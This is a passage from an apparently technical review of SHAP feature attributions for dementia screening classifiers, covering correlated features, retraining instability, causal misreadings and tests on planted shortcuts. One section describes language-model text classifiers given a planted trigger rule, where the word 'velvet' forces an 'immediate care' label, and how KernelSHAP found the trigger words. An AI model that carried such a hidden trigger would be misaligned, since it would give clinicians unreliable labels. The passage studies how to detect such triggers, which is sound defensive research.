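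*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways to avoid this. Aas, Jullum and Løland, for example, draw the unknown values from a statistical model of how the features vary together. That model is hard to fit. Kumar and colleagues point out that an exact calculation needs a separate distribution for every set of known features. With 21 features there are about two million such sets, and the Hong Kong study had only 334 training participants. An error in the fitted model would change the SHAP values even if the classifier stayed the same.

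Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on whether the explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and they tested each method on a task that suited it. For the "true to the model" case, they trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. They then replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking included features that had little or no effect on the model.

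They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso model, a regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional SHAP ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional one, because it also assigned importance to genes that the Lasso had dropped. But interventional SHAP did about as well when they used an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

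A shortcut check is mainly about the model, so interventional SHAP is the better default. It measures whether the classifier's output changes when one input changes and the rest stay fixed. Kumar and colleagues note that KernelSHAP is interventional in practice, although its definition is conditional. If Kang and colleagues used KernelSHAP, their ranking is probably interventional.

Conditional SHAP measures how much a feature reveals about the classifier's output, even if the feature isn't an input. It can therefore help detect shortcuts that aren't among the inputs. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index wasn't an input, so interventional SHAP assigned it no credit. When the researchers added it to the conditional explanation, it received credit because it is correlated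 with the inputs.

The Hong Kong team could add age, test site or recording noise to an explanation in the same way. A large conditional value would show that the predictions vary with the suspected shortcut, but not why. Predictions could vary with age, for instance, because the study groups differed in age or because dementia is more common in older people. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find these links. A table of average predicted risk by site would often be enough to show a link with test site.

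### When retraining changes the ranking

Correlated features can also change places when developers retrain a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that this problem has no complete solution. Their theorem concerns three properties that developers might want from a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it orders the features as that model's attributions do.
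- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

By the theorem, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for every pair of features in a correlated group, one feature ranks higher in some model and the other ranks higher in another. Suppose 10-minute recall has the larger attribution in one retrained model and 30-minute recall has the larger attribution in another. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say 10-minute recall. A stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model in which 30-minute recall has the larger attribution. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

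The condition about reversals is essential, and correlation alone doesn't guarantee it. Caraker and colleagues derive it for features that are interchangeable in the data, when the training method treats them alike and involves some randomness. Each order then occurs half the time. They also prove that conditional SHAP doesn't avoid the problem when the features have equal effects and the same causal role.

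Their experiments show why similar importance matters. They trained 50 XGBoost models on measurements of breast tumour cells. Two measurements of cell size, with a correlation of 0.98, changed places in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, changed places in only 2% because one feature was clearly more important. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much.

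In the Hong Kong classifier, the two word counts are the most obvious candidates to swap ranks, because they are probably strongly correlated and about equally useful. Memory and education are less alike, so the theorem gives no particular reason to expect them to swap.

### How common the problem is

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if the less common order of any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in more than 10% of the models. By this definition, 52 of the datasets were unstable (68%, 95% confidence interval 56% to 77%). The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 to 99.

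These figures don't show how often retraining would change a clinical conclusion. A single pair is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, even if both features are unimportant, and larger datasets have more pairs. Six of nine datasets in a health-related subset were unstable, but that subset includes one on software defects and one on biodegradable chemicals. With only 20 models, the survey could also have missed pairs close to the 10% threshold.

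Stability also depends on the choice of model. On the breast tumour data, 87% of feature pairs were unstable across 20 neural networks, compared with 37% for XGBoost. To test whether KernelSHAP's sampling could explain the neural network result, the researchers repeatedly explained a single network with different background data. Only 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 background cases and 4% with 200, so most of the instability came from retraining.

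Other measures of stability can miss such swaps. Two recall scores could swap places in every subsample and still look stable by the top-ten count in *Morphological Simplification in Alzheimer's Disease*, as long as both stayed in the top ten. Correlation also may not explain every change in a ranking. The two OASIS-2 models that Ghiasi and colleagues compared disagreed about much more than closely related features.

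### Testing and averaging over retrained models

To find unstable pairs, Caraker and colleagues suggest retraining the model M times and computing each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in every model. For two features, $\bar d$ is the average difference between these values and s is the standard deviation of the difference across models. The test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{|\bar d|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

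If Z is below 1.96, they treat the features as tied. They recommend five models for a first look and at least 25 for pairs that appear unstable.

A Z value above 1.96 shows which feature has the larger SHAP value on average, but a single model may still reverse the order. According to the paper's formula, a pair that only just passes with 25 models would be reversed in about 35% of individual models, and one that only just passes with five would be reversed in about 19%. Developers should report how often the order changes as well as the test result. A low Z from five models isn't strong evidence of a tie, because a real difference may take more models to detect.

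The proposed remedy, DASH, averages the mean absolute SHAP values over many retrained models. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features changed places from 18.7% to 3.7%. The rate fell more slowly for the two measurements of cell size, from 44.8% with one model to 29.8% with 25. The paper reports a rate of zero with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so each average of 50 probably used the same ones. Their formula suggests that this pair would need about 120 models to reach 5%.

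SHAP values averaged across retrained models describe what a training procedure tends to produce, but patients receive predictions from one classifier. If that classifier relies heavily on a shortcut that most of the retrained models use only a little, the average will not show it. Developers should report both the average and the SHAP values of the classifier they plan to use.

### A procedure for correlated features

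Developers can start most simply with a table of correlations between all the features, including suspected shortcuts that the model doesn't receive, such as age and site. This table will miss some dependencies. Suppose the two word counts have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.9. Their difference then has a correlation of only about 0.22 with the ten-minute count, even though the two counts determine it exactly. To catch this, developers can also use a linear regression to predict each feature from all the others. A perfect fit reveals an exact sum or difference. Pass marks need a separate check because they aren't linear.

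The developers then group overlapping features before they see any SHAP values. Otherwise, they could keep merging features until memory ranked highest. For the Hong Kong classifier, they could use the same eight groups that would make an exact calculation practical, with the whole word list as one group. The standardised recall scores are hard to place because they also contain information about age and schooling. The team could decide in advance to calculate the results twice, once with these scores in the memory group and once with them in their own group.

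Next comes group SHAP, which measures the influence of a whole group. For each patient, the developers add up the SHAP values in the group, keeping their signs. They then take the absolute value of the total and average it over all n patients:

$$G_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|\sum_{i \in g}\phi_i^{(k)}\right|$$

Here g is the group and $\phi_i^{(k)}$ is the SHAP value of feature i for patient k. In the invented linear model, memory gets 1.60 and naming gets 0.96 with all three sets of weights. The site shortcut gets 0.96 whether the model puts the weight on one feature or spreads it over three.

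The order of these steps matters. Adding up the bars of an ordinary SHAP plot would give memory 6.38 when the weights are 5 and -3, because the bars omit the signs that make the two recall scores nearly cancel. It would also overstate the importance of large groups. Suppose eight features have no effect, but sampling errors give each a mean absolute value of 0.04, as in the earlier example. Their bars add up to 0.32, whereas adding the signed values first gives only about 0.11 if the errors are independent.

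Group totals can still depend on the number of copies when features interact. In the earlier invented classifier with log-odds of -1 + 2L + N + L·N, recall had a SHAP value of 2.5 and naming 1.5. Kumar and colleagues derive a formula for conditional SHAP values when a model has an exact copy of one feature. If recall is duplicated in this classifier, the formula gives each copy about 1.17 and naming 1.67. The copies together get 2.33 instead of 2.5, because naming now comes after at least one of them in two thirds of the possible orders instead of half.

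Developers can avoid this by treating each group as a single feature in the SHAP calculation, so that the explainer reveals all its members at once. This also prevents impossible combinations within the word list, since all eight values come from the same person. The explainer could still mismatch groups, for example by combining one person's standardised scores with another person's schooling.

The developers then retrain the model many times, repeating the group calculation each time on the same held-out patients with the same background data. When Caraker and colleagues kept the test set fixed, the number of unstable pairs in the breast tumour data fell from 162 to 102, so part of the apparent instability came from explaining different cases.

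Changing the random seed is enough to produce different models with a neural network or with XGBoost that uses random sampling. It would do little for the Hong Kong SVM, because training an SVM on the same people with the same settings gives essentially the same classifier. The team would need to train it on different random samples of the participants. Caraker and colleagues tried this with XGBoost after turning off its internal randomness. All 50 models gave identical rankings when trained on the same data, but 45 feature pairs were unstable when each model was trained on a different 80% of the data.

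Finally, the developers report features as tied when the evidence doesn't support an order. For example, using invented numbers, they might report that the Hong Kong classifier's word-list group ranked above education in 96 of 100 retrained models, while the 10-minute and 30-minute counts swapped places in 41. They would then describe the two counts as interchangeable and base their conclusion on the word-list group.

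A high group total shows that the classifier relies on the word-list scores, but it can't show whether those scores contain a shortcut. A low total doesn't prove that a group is unimportant, because features in another group may carry the same information. Removing the group and retraining the classifier tests more directly whether it can perform well without that group.

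## Why a SHAP value is not evidence of a cause

When a feature ranks high, readers may take it as support for any of three claims:

- The classifier's output depends on the feature.
- The feature is associated with the disease.
- Changing the feature would change the disease.

A SHAP value is evidence only about the classifier's output. The evidence that delayed recall is associated with Alzheimer's disease comes from clinical research, and changing the score would not change the disease. Someone who memorised the 16 words before the appointment would get a better score and a lower predicted risk, but would be no healthier.

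Delayed recall is an easy case because clinicians already know how it relates to the disease. These claims are easier to confuse when the feature is hearing, education or a habit such as volunteering.

### High SHAP values without any association

A model can rely heavily on a feature that has no association with the disease. In an invented example, hearing loss lowers scores on a word list that an examiner reads aloud, so a person's recall deficit is

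$$R = D + H$$

where D is the severity of the disease and H is hearing loss. D and H are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model receives R and H but not D. It can still recover D exactly by subtracting hearing loss:

$$f = R - H = D$$

Hearing loss is a suppressor here, a feature unrelated to the disease that the model uses to remove noise from another feature. Without hearing loss as an input, the model would have only the recall deficit, which has a correlation of 0.71 with the disease because half of the deficit's variance comes from hearing.

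The interventional SHAP values are R for the recall deficit and -H for hearing loss. Their mean absolute values are about 1.13 and 0.80, so hearing loss gets 41% of the total (0.80 / (1.13 + 0.80)), even though it is uncorrelated with the disease. Conditional SHAP would still give it 31%.

Two people with the same recall deficit show what the model is doing:

| Person | Disease | Hearing loss | Recall deficit | SHAP for recall deficit | SHAP for hearing loss | Output |
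|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | +2 | -2 | 0 |

B's negative value means that poor hearing explains B's low recall, so there is no need to suspect dementia. A reader could easily misread it as showing that poor hearing protects against dementia.

Even the claim that the model "uses" hearing loss needs care. If a hearing aid reduced B's hearing loss to 0, the recall deficit would also fall to 0 and the output would stay the same. The output changes only if someone edits the hearing loss value without changing the recall score, as interventional SHAP does. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to question what it means for a model to base its decision on a feature.

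Switching to another popular method usually doesn't help. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for several methods on a problem of this type. Most of the methods gave the suppressor some importance, including permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values worsens a model's performance.

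### When a high-ranked non-marker is useful

A feature that isn't a marker can therefore rank high without being a shortcut. In the example, removing hearing loss would cause false alarms for people like B and make the model worse. Haufe and colleagues suggest that age could play a similar role in a model that uses blood pressure. Even if the disease were unrelated to age, the model would need a person's age to determine whether their blood pressure was unusual for that age. Clinicians make the same kind of adjustment when they correct test scores for schooling, although the Hong Kong classifier's response to education had the opposite sign.

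A suppressor can still fail in a new clinic. Suppose the clinic shows people the words in print, so hearing no longer affects recall and R equals D. The model would still subtract hearing loss, so its output would be D - H. The output's correlation with the disease would fall from 1 to 0.71, and the model would underestimate the risk of people with poor hearing.

Developers can look for suppressors by measuring each feature's correlation with the label and with the model's output. In the example, hearing loss has zero correlation with both. A shortcut that works on its own would correlate with both, since it predicts the label in the study data. Wilming and colleagues found that a method based on the covariance between each feature and the output correctly gave their suppressor a score of zero.

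A zero correlation doesn't prove that a feature is a suppressor, because some features are informative only in combination. If two independent traits each occur in half of people, and the disease affects exactly those who have one trait but not the other, neither trait predicts the disease on its own, but together they predict it perfectly. In real data, hearing impairment would probably be associated with the disease as well as with recall errors, because the 2024 Lancet Commission report on dementia lists it among 14 modifiable risk factors.

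### When a risk factor appears protective

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how a SHAP value can point in the wrong direction. In their example, a doctor tests a patient for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The blood glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U$$

where C is the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise. Without noise, a reading of 129 could come from a healthy person who ate 110 units of carbohydrate or a person with diabetes who ate 10. Among people with the same reading, a bigger breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely, and carbohydrate gets negative Shapley values. Nobody should conclude that a large breakfast prevents diabetes.

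A causal diagram, which draws an arrow from each cause to its effects, makes the problem easier to see:

$$\text{breakfast} \rightarrow \text{glucose reading} \leftarrow \text{diabetes}$$

The glucose reading is a collider, which is a common effect of two causes, in this case breakfast and diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the population, but they become related once the reading is known. If the reading is high, learning that the patient ate breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because breakfast can explain the high reading.

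The same mechanism can reverse the sign of a real risk factor. Martin and Haufe simulated patients in whom a high body mass index was associated with a higher risk of type 2 diabetes. When the features also included two measures of blood sugar, a high body mass index got negative Shapley values. A high body mass index raises blood sugar for reasons other than diabetes, so if two people have the same blood sugar, the heavier one is less likely to have the disease.

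### When an association isn't an effect

Suppose that early disease makes people give up volunteering and later leads to a diagnosis:

$$\text{volunteering} \leftarrow \text{early disease} \rightarrow \text{diagnosis}$$

The diagram has no arrow from volunteering to the disease, so volunteering has no effect on the disease. In an invented group of 1,000 people, 200 have early disease. Forty of these 200 volunteer, as do 400 of the 800 healthy people. So 9% of the 440 volunteers have early disease, compared with 29% of the 560 people who don't volunteer.

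A model that receives only whether a person volunteered would predict a disease risk of about 9% for volunteers and 29% for everyone else. Compared with the average of 20%, volunteering gets a SHAP value of about -11 percentage points and not volunteering gets about +9. These values correctly describe the model. But if a programme persuaded everyone to volunteer, the model would predict about 91 cases, while 200 people would still have the disease.

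A feature can also have an effect and get no credit. Suppose that education raises recall scores, and a classifier uses only those scores:

$$\text{education} \rightarrow \text{recall score} \rightarrow \text{predicted risk}$$

If each extra year of schooling adds 0.3 words to a person's recall, and the classifier subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds for each word recalled (both figures are invented), ten more years of schooling would lower the log-odds by 1.5. But interventional SHAP gives education a value of zero because the classifier doesn't use it directly. The value would still be zero if schooling kept recall high by delaying the disease itself. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on how the calculation treats the unknown features.

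### A ranking of life exposures

These problems matter most when researchers use SHAP to suggest what people should change. In *Modeling the importance of life exposure factors on memory performance*, Fletcher, Chanti‐Ketterl and colleagues (2025) studied 2,245 older adults from two Californian cohorts, KHANDLE and STAR, which both excluded people with a recorded diagnosis of dementia. An XGBoost model predicted each person's episodic memory score from age, sex, ethnicity and 12 "life exposure factors", such as education, sleep and exercise.

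Age had the largest mean absolute SHAP value (0.209), followed by sex (0.201), education (0.112), and volunteering and income (0.054 each). The researchers also made waterfall plots for small groups of participants. In the caption, they call such plots "powerful tools in determining individual LEFs [life exposure factors] to target" in personalised efforts to reduce dementia risk. They suggest that volunteering, physical activity and sleep programmes "may serve as protective factors for memory performance".

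The data can't show whether volunteering would help memory. Participants reported their volunteering over the past year in the same wave that measured their memory, so people with declining memory may already have stopped volunteering. Excluding people with diagnosed dementia makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since memory can decline well before a diagnosis. Good health could also make people more likely to volunteer and help them keep their memory, and the model did not include conditions such as cardiovascular disease.

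Even if the whole association were causal, the effect would be small. About 48% of participants volunteered, and for a yes-or-no feature split this evenly, the mean absolute SHAP value is roughly half the difference in predicted score between the two answers. Volunteering therefore changed the predicted score by about 0.11 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.88.

Fletcher and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They call for research into "potential causal mechanisms underlying these associations", using repeated measurements over time and causal inference methods. But the suggestion about individual targets appears directly under the plots, where a clinician is more likely to see it.

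A second analysis of the same 2,245 people shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of features. In *The importance of modifiable lifestyle factors for episodic memory*, Berg, Sinclair and colleagues (2025) used LightGBM and a longer list of features, which included games, classes, lung function and social standing. The mean absolute SHAP value of volunteering fell from 0.054 to 0.022. The longer list may not explain the whole drop, because the type of model also changed. Either way, the effect of volunteering on these people can't have depended on which analysis researchers ran.

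Light exercise had a value of zero in the second analysis, while lung function had 0.078, the highest of any lifestyle factor. Berg and colleagues suggest that lung function had a higher value partly because the study measured it directly, whereas participants reported their own exercise. Another possible explanation is that exercise helps memory by improving lung function, so lung function's value may include some of the benefit of exercise. The zero therefore doesn't justify telling patients that walking has no benefit.

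Berg and colleagues are more explicit about causation, warning that poor cognition may limit what people do and that quitting a hobby can be an early sign of dementia. They write that "causal inference is beyond the scope of our method". Yet they propose that clinicians ask patients about their lifestyles to find changes that might benefit memory, and they call all three of their groups of factors "worthy of intervention consideration". I-CONECT, a randomised trial they cite, offers better support for social activity. It found some evidence that regular conversations improved cognition in socially isolated people aged 75 and over.

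### A paper about correlation and causation

*Correlation vs causation in Alzheimer's disease* states that high SHAP values "reflect predictive power rather than mechanistic influence". It acknowledges that scores such as the MMSE and MoCA may predict the diagnosis because they reflect "downstream consequences of disease progression". To find causes, it recommends long-term studies, causal diagrams and Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment.

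The paper is less careful elsewhere, where it suggests that a feature may be picking up signals "linked to causal mechanisms" if the model relies on it heavily even though its correlations are only moderate. A suppressor also fits that description, and hearing loss in the invented example had no correlation with the disease at all. The paper's highest-ranked feature, the Clinical Dementia Rating, can't cause the disease either, because it is a clinician's rating of symptoms.

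### What-if readings of a prediction

Clinicians can make the same mistake without SHAP by changing one input and comparing the predictions. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PREDICT, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk based on data from more than 400,000 people. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, the model predicts a five-year risk of 15%. Changing the medication input to "no" lowers the prediction to 11%.

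Stopping the medication would probably not lower her risk. Doctors prescribe it to people already diagnosed with high blood pressure, and the model doesn't include that diagnosis. The diagnosis is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. A SHAP value for the medication would have the same problem, because SHAP also works by comparing the model's outputs for different inputs.

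In another example, the problem came from including a consequence of the exposure as an input. A model of deaths from COVID-19 among more than 17 million British adults gave smokers a lower risk than non-smokers with otherwise similar inputs. The inputs included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so the model attributed part of the harm from smoking to those diseases. Its developers had warned against a causal reading. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers still took the result at first as evidence that smoking was protective, and France nearly excluded smokers from its measures to shield vulnerable people.

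A screening classifier doesn't need to identify causes, as long as its predictions are accurate for the clinic's own patients. But a clinician who uses a waterfall plot to advise a patient on how to lower their risk is treating the plotted features as causes, and SHAP values are not evidence that they are.

### What a causal claim needs

Researchers who want to claim that volunteering protects memory should first draw a causal diagram and defend it. The diagram shows which variables to adjust for, meaning which ones to hold equal when comparing volunteers with other people:

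- A confounder, such as earlier health, affects both volunteering and later memory. Researchers should adjust for it.
- A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. If volunteering helps by increasing social contact, adjusting for social contact would hide some of the benefit.
- A collider is a common effect, like the glucose reading. Adjusting for it can create an association that didn't exist.

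A prediction model may include all of these, because any of them can improve its accuracy. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the predictors separately from the variables used to adjust for confounding.

Timing also matters. A better study would start with people who don't volunteer, measure their memory and health, and then compare those who start volunteering with those who don't over several years. It would still assume that the researchers had measured all the important confounders.

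A randomised trial avoids that assumption by using chance to decide who joins a volunteering programme, so early disease cannot determine who is in which group. But van Geloven and colleagues point out that trials are often small, have strict entry rules and lose participants, so their results may not apply to every patient.

### Causal Shapley values

Some researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the Shapley calculation. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the model's output for a set S of known features as

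$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

The "do" means setting the features in S to the patient's values and letting whatever those features cause change as well. Interventional SHAP, despite its name, leaves out these further changes, so it gives no credit for indirect effects, such as the effect of education through recall.

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the diagram. Schooling and recall are both standardised and have a correlation of 0.6. The classifier's output is -2 times the recall score, and the patient is one standard deviation above average on both features.

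| Method and assumed diagram | Schooling | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP, no diagram | 0 | -2.0 |
| Causal Shapley, schooling raises recall | -0.6 | -1.4 |
| Causal Shapley, family wealth raises both | 0 | -2.0 |
| Asymmetric causal Shapley, schooling raises recall | -1.2 | -0.8 |

If schooling raises recall, setting schooling to the patient's value changes the expected output from 0 to -1.2. This change occurs only when schooling is set before recall, so averaging over the two orders gives schooling a value of -0.6. Asymmetric Shapley values count only the order in which the cause comes before its effect, so schooling gets the full -1.2. If family wealth instead raises both schooling and recall, changing schooling does not affect recall, and schooling gets a value of zero.

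The classifier, the patient and the correlation are the same in every row, so we can't tell from the data which row is right. Heskes and colleagues let users put the features into groups in causal order, and state whether the features within each group affect each other or share a hidden cause, instead of drawing a complete diagram. But Ter-Minassian and colleagues warn that these methods may "force" an explanation to fit the assumed diagram, and advise against using them when clinicians don't know enough to draw one.

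The asymmetric version is especially sensitive to the assumed causal graph. In the earlier example, where a person is affected if they have exactly one of two traits, each trait gets a value of 1/4 for an affected person. Heskes and colleagues show that adding an arrow of zero strength from one trait to the other changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2, although the data are the same.

*Causal SHAP* (2025) instead uses an algorithm to learn the diagram from the data. This saves work, but observational data usually fit more than one diagram, so the result still depends on assumptions.

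Even with the right diagram, causal Shapley values describe effects on the model's output, not on the disease. In the hearing example, they would give hearing loss a value of -H/2, because the model still subtracts it whenever the recall score is already known. Martin and Haufe found the same problem with breakfast and diabetes. Their method, cc-Shapley, gives breakfast a value of zero because it measures how much a feature reveals about the disease while treating the other features as set by intervention. It also needs a known diagram and new models fitted for each combination of features. Since cc-Shapley explains the disease and not a particular trained model, it can't replace SHAP for checking what a classifier relies on.

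### How to word the result

Authors can avoid most causal misreadings by saying that a feature changes the *prediction*. Fletcher and colleagues define a feature's "impact" as its contribution "to memory for a single participant", but a SHAP value is a contribution to that participant's predicted memory score. Padmanabhan and colleagues use better wording, describing their explanations as "associations learned by the model". They also warn that a high SHAP value could come from a proxy, a feature that stands in for something the study didn't measure.

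The sentences below use invented results.

| Avoid | Write instead | What the first sentence would need |
|---|---|---|
| "Poor recall drives dementia." | "Delayed recall had the largest mean absolute SHAP value in this classifier." | Evidence that recall affects the disease, which is unlikely for a symptom |
| "SHAP identified hearing loss as a marker of dementia." | "The classifier's output depended on hearing loss. Hearing loss alone did not separate the two groups." | Clinical evidence of an association with the disease |
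| "Hearing loss protects against dementia." | "Among people with the same recall score, the classifier predicted a lower risk for those with poorer hearing." | A study designed to estimate the effect of hearing loss |
| "Education doesn't matter, because its SHAP value was zero." | "Education received no SHAP credit in a model that also included test scores, which education may affect." | An estimate of the total effect of education, including its effect through the scores |
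| "This patient could lower her risk by five points by volunteering." | "Not volunteering added five points to this patient's predicted risk, relative to the background data." | A trial, or long-term data with a stated diagram and adjustment for confounders |

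## How well attributions find shortcuts that are known to be there

To measure how often SHAP rankings miss shortcuts, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data by linking an irrelevant signal to the label. They train a model on this data and confirm that its output follows the signal. They also train a comparison model on data without the link.

The detection rate is the share of shortcut-using models in which an attribution method flags the signal. The false alarm rate is the share of comparison models in which it flags the same signal. Both rates are needed because a method that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. The earlier calculation of how much evidence a matching ranking provides had to use invented rates of this kind.

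### A decisive shortcut with its own feature

SHAP can be very good at finding known shortcuts under favourable conditions. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited language models that sort text into fixed categories and return a probability for each. One test gave the models routine medical notes and a planted rule, such as classifying any note containing "velvet" as needing immediate care. The features were the words in the note.

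Deleting a lone code word lowered the probability of "immediate" from about 98% to below 1%, so the models relied on it. Across four models, KernelSHAP ranked the code words above all other words in all 148 evaluations in which the model followed the rule.

This held even when any one of three code words was enough to trigger the rule. Deleting one word at a time found only 64% of the code words in that case, because the other two kept the probability high. KernelSHAP also tries combinations in which all three are missing. This could also help in a clinical table where two features reveal the same shortcut and either is enough to change the prediction.

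Real shortcuts are usually harder to find. Each code word was a separate feature that could decide the outcome, and Delaunay knew which words to look for. A shortcut in a screening classifier may shift the predicted risk only a little, and disease markers can rank above it.

Delaunay also generated 300 emergency notes containing clinical warning signs, such as very low blood pressure, and neutral background. A third included an alarming but uninformative sentence, for example that the patient's family was extremely worried. The table shows where the top-ranked words came from when the smallest model classified a note correctly. For each note, Delaunay counted as many top-ranked words as there were words in the warning signs.

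| Source of the top-ranked words | KernelSHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical warning signs | 48–49% | 33–34% |
| Alarming distractors, in notes that had one | 14–19% | 25–26% |

KernelSHAP ranked the warning signs higher than chance and the distractors lower, although about half of the top words were not from the warning signs. This is some evidence that KernelSHAP has a low false alarm rate, but it doesn't measure how well it detects shortcuts. Delaunay added the distractors only during testing, and equally often at every level of urgency, so the models could not have learned them as a shortcut.

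### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An older experiment shows that finding a shortcut depends heavily on knowing what to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class.

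They counted a network as using the shortcut only if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into the linked class. For a normal network, that share had to be below 10% for every signal. They then tested four attribution methods for images, including Integrated Gradients but not SHAP.

When Adebayo and colleagues explained images that contained the tag, the attribution methods highlighted it. The methods worked poorly for the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there. False alarms were also common. The researchers scored how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. On hand X-rays, the scores were 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that used the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for those that didn't. On dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.71 for a network that used the tag and 0.76 for one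 that ignored it.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw no explanation gave the shortcut-using classifier a median rating of 4. People who saw attribution maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. Only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. That group had been warned and had seen a different kind of explanation, which measures how a model responds to a concept that the user names in advance.

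Clinicians may spot an unsuspected shortcut in a table of test scores by its name, as with the priest's visit. A shortcut inside the recall score has no name of its own, so they have no more help finding it than the people whom Adebayo and colleagues didn't warn about a shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining the model's output for the class linked to the suspected signal, using inputs that contain that signal. Developers who suspect that a screening classifier relies on features of one clinic's recordings should therefore compute SHAP values for patients from that clinic and include other clinics in the background data.

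### Attributions that follow what stands out

Attributions may highlight a planted signal only because it is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. They made three versions of the training data: one with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with it on half of each, and one without watermarks. The table gives the AUROC of networks trained on each version.

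| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained with the uneven watermarks had learned a shortcut, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. An attribution method that detects shortcuts should therefore give the watermark more importance in these networks than in the others.

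Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from a neural network's gradients. For each image, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average for all pixels. This ratio was around 2 for images with a watermark and around 1 for the same images without it, regardless of how they had trained the network.

Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation (R²) in this ratio (63% for Gradient SHAP). Whether watermarks were spread unevenly or evenly in the training data explained at most 3% (2% for Gradient SHAP). This small effect was statistically significant and in the right direction, but it would be of little use to someone examining a single network. Watermarks received the most importance in networks trained without them.

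Treating a highlighted watermark as proof of a shortcut would correctly flag nearly every network that used the shortcut, but it would also wrongly flag nearly every other network. The attributions may still have been accurate. Networks trained without watermarks did worse on images that had them, so the watermark affected their output. Those trained with evenly spread watermarks may have used the watermark pixels to recover the animal underneath, much as a model can use hearing loss to correct a recall score.

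The analysis also discarded the signs of the attributions, so Clark and colleagues' ratio could not distinguish a watermark that a network uses as evidence for "dog" from one that merely disturbs the network. The first should usually push the output towards "dog", whereas the second might push it either way. A beeswarm plot of signed SHAP values could show this difference.

They then reversed the colour encoding, so that darker pixels had higher values. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but Gradient SHAP now gave the marked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. This is probably because the reference image was all zeros, which meant black in the original encoding and white in the reversed one, and a pale watermark differs more from black than from white.

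The team found a similar pattern with brightness in 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. Networks trained on darkened pictures of animals and brightened pictures of vehicles relied on brightness so heavily that their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness was no longer linked to the class. Yet the importance Gradient SHAP assigned to brightness depended mostly on how bright the test picture was.

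### From pixels to test scores

The reversed colours have a simple equivalent in test scores. Suppose a linear classifier subtracts 0.5 (an invented weight) from the log-odds for each word recalled, and a person recalls 7 of 16 words. Recall gets a SHAP value of -3.5 relative to a reference of zero words recalled. If the developers instead record the number of words missed, the person scores 9, and the SHAP value is +4.5 relative to a reference of zero words missed.

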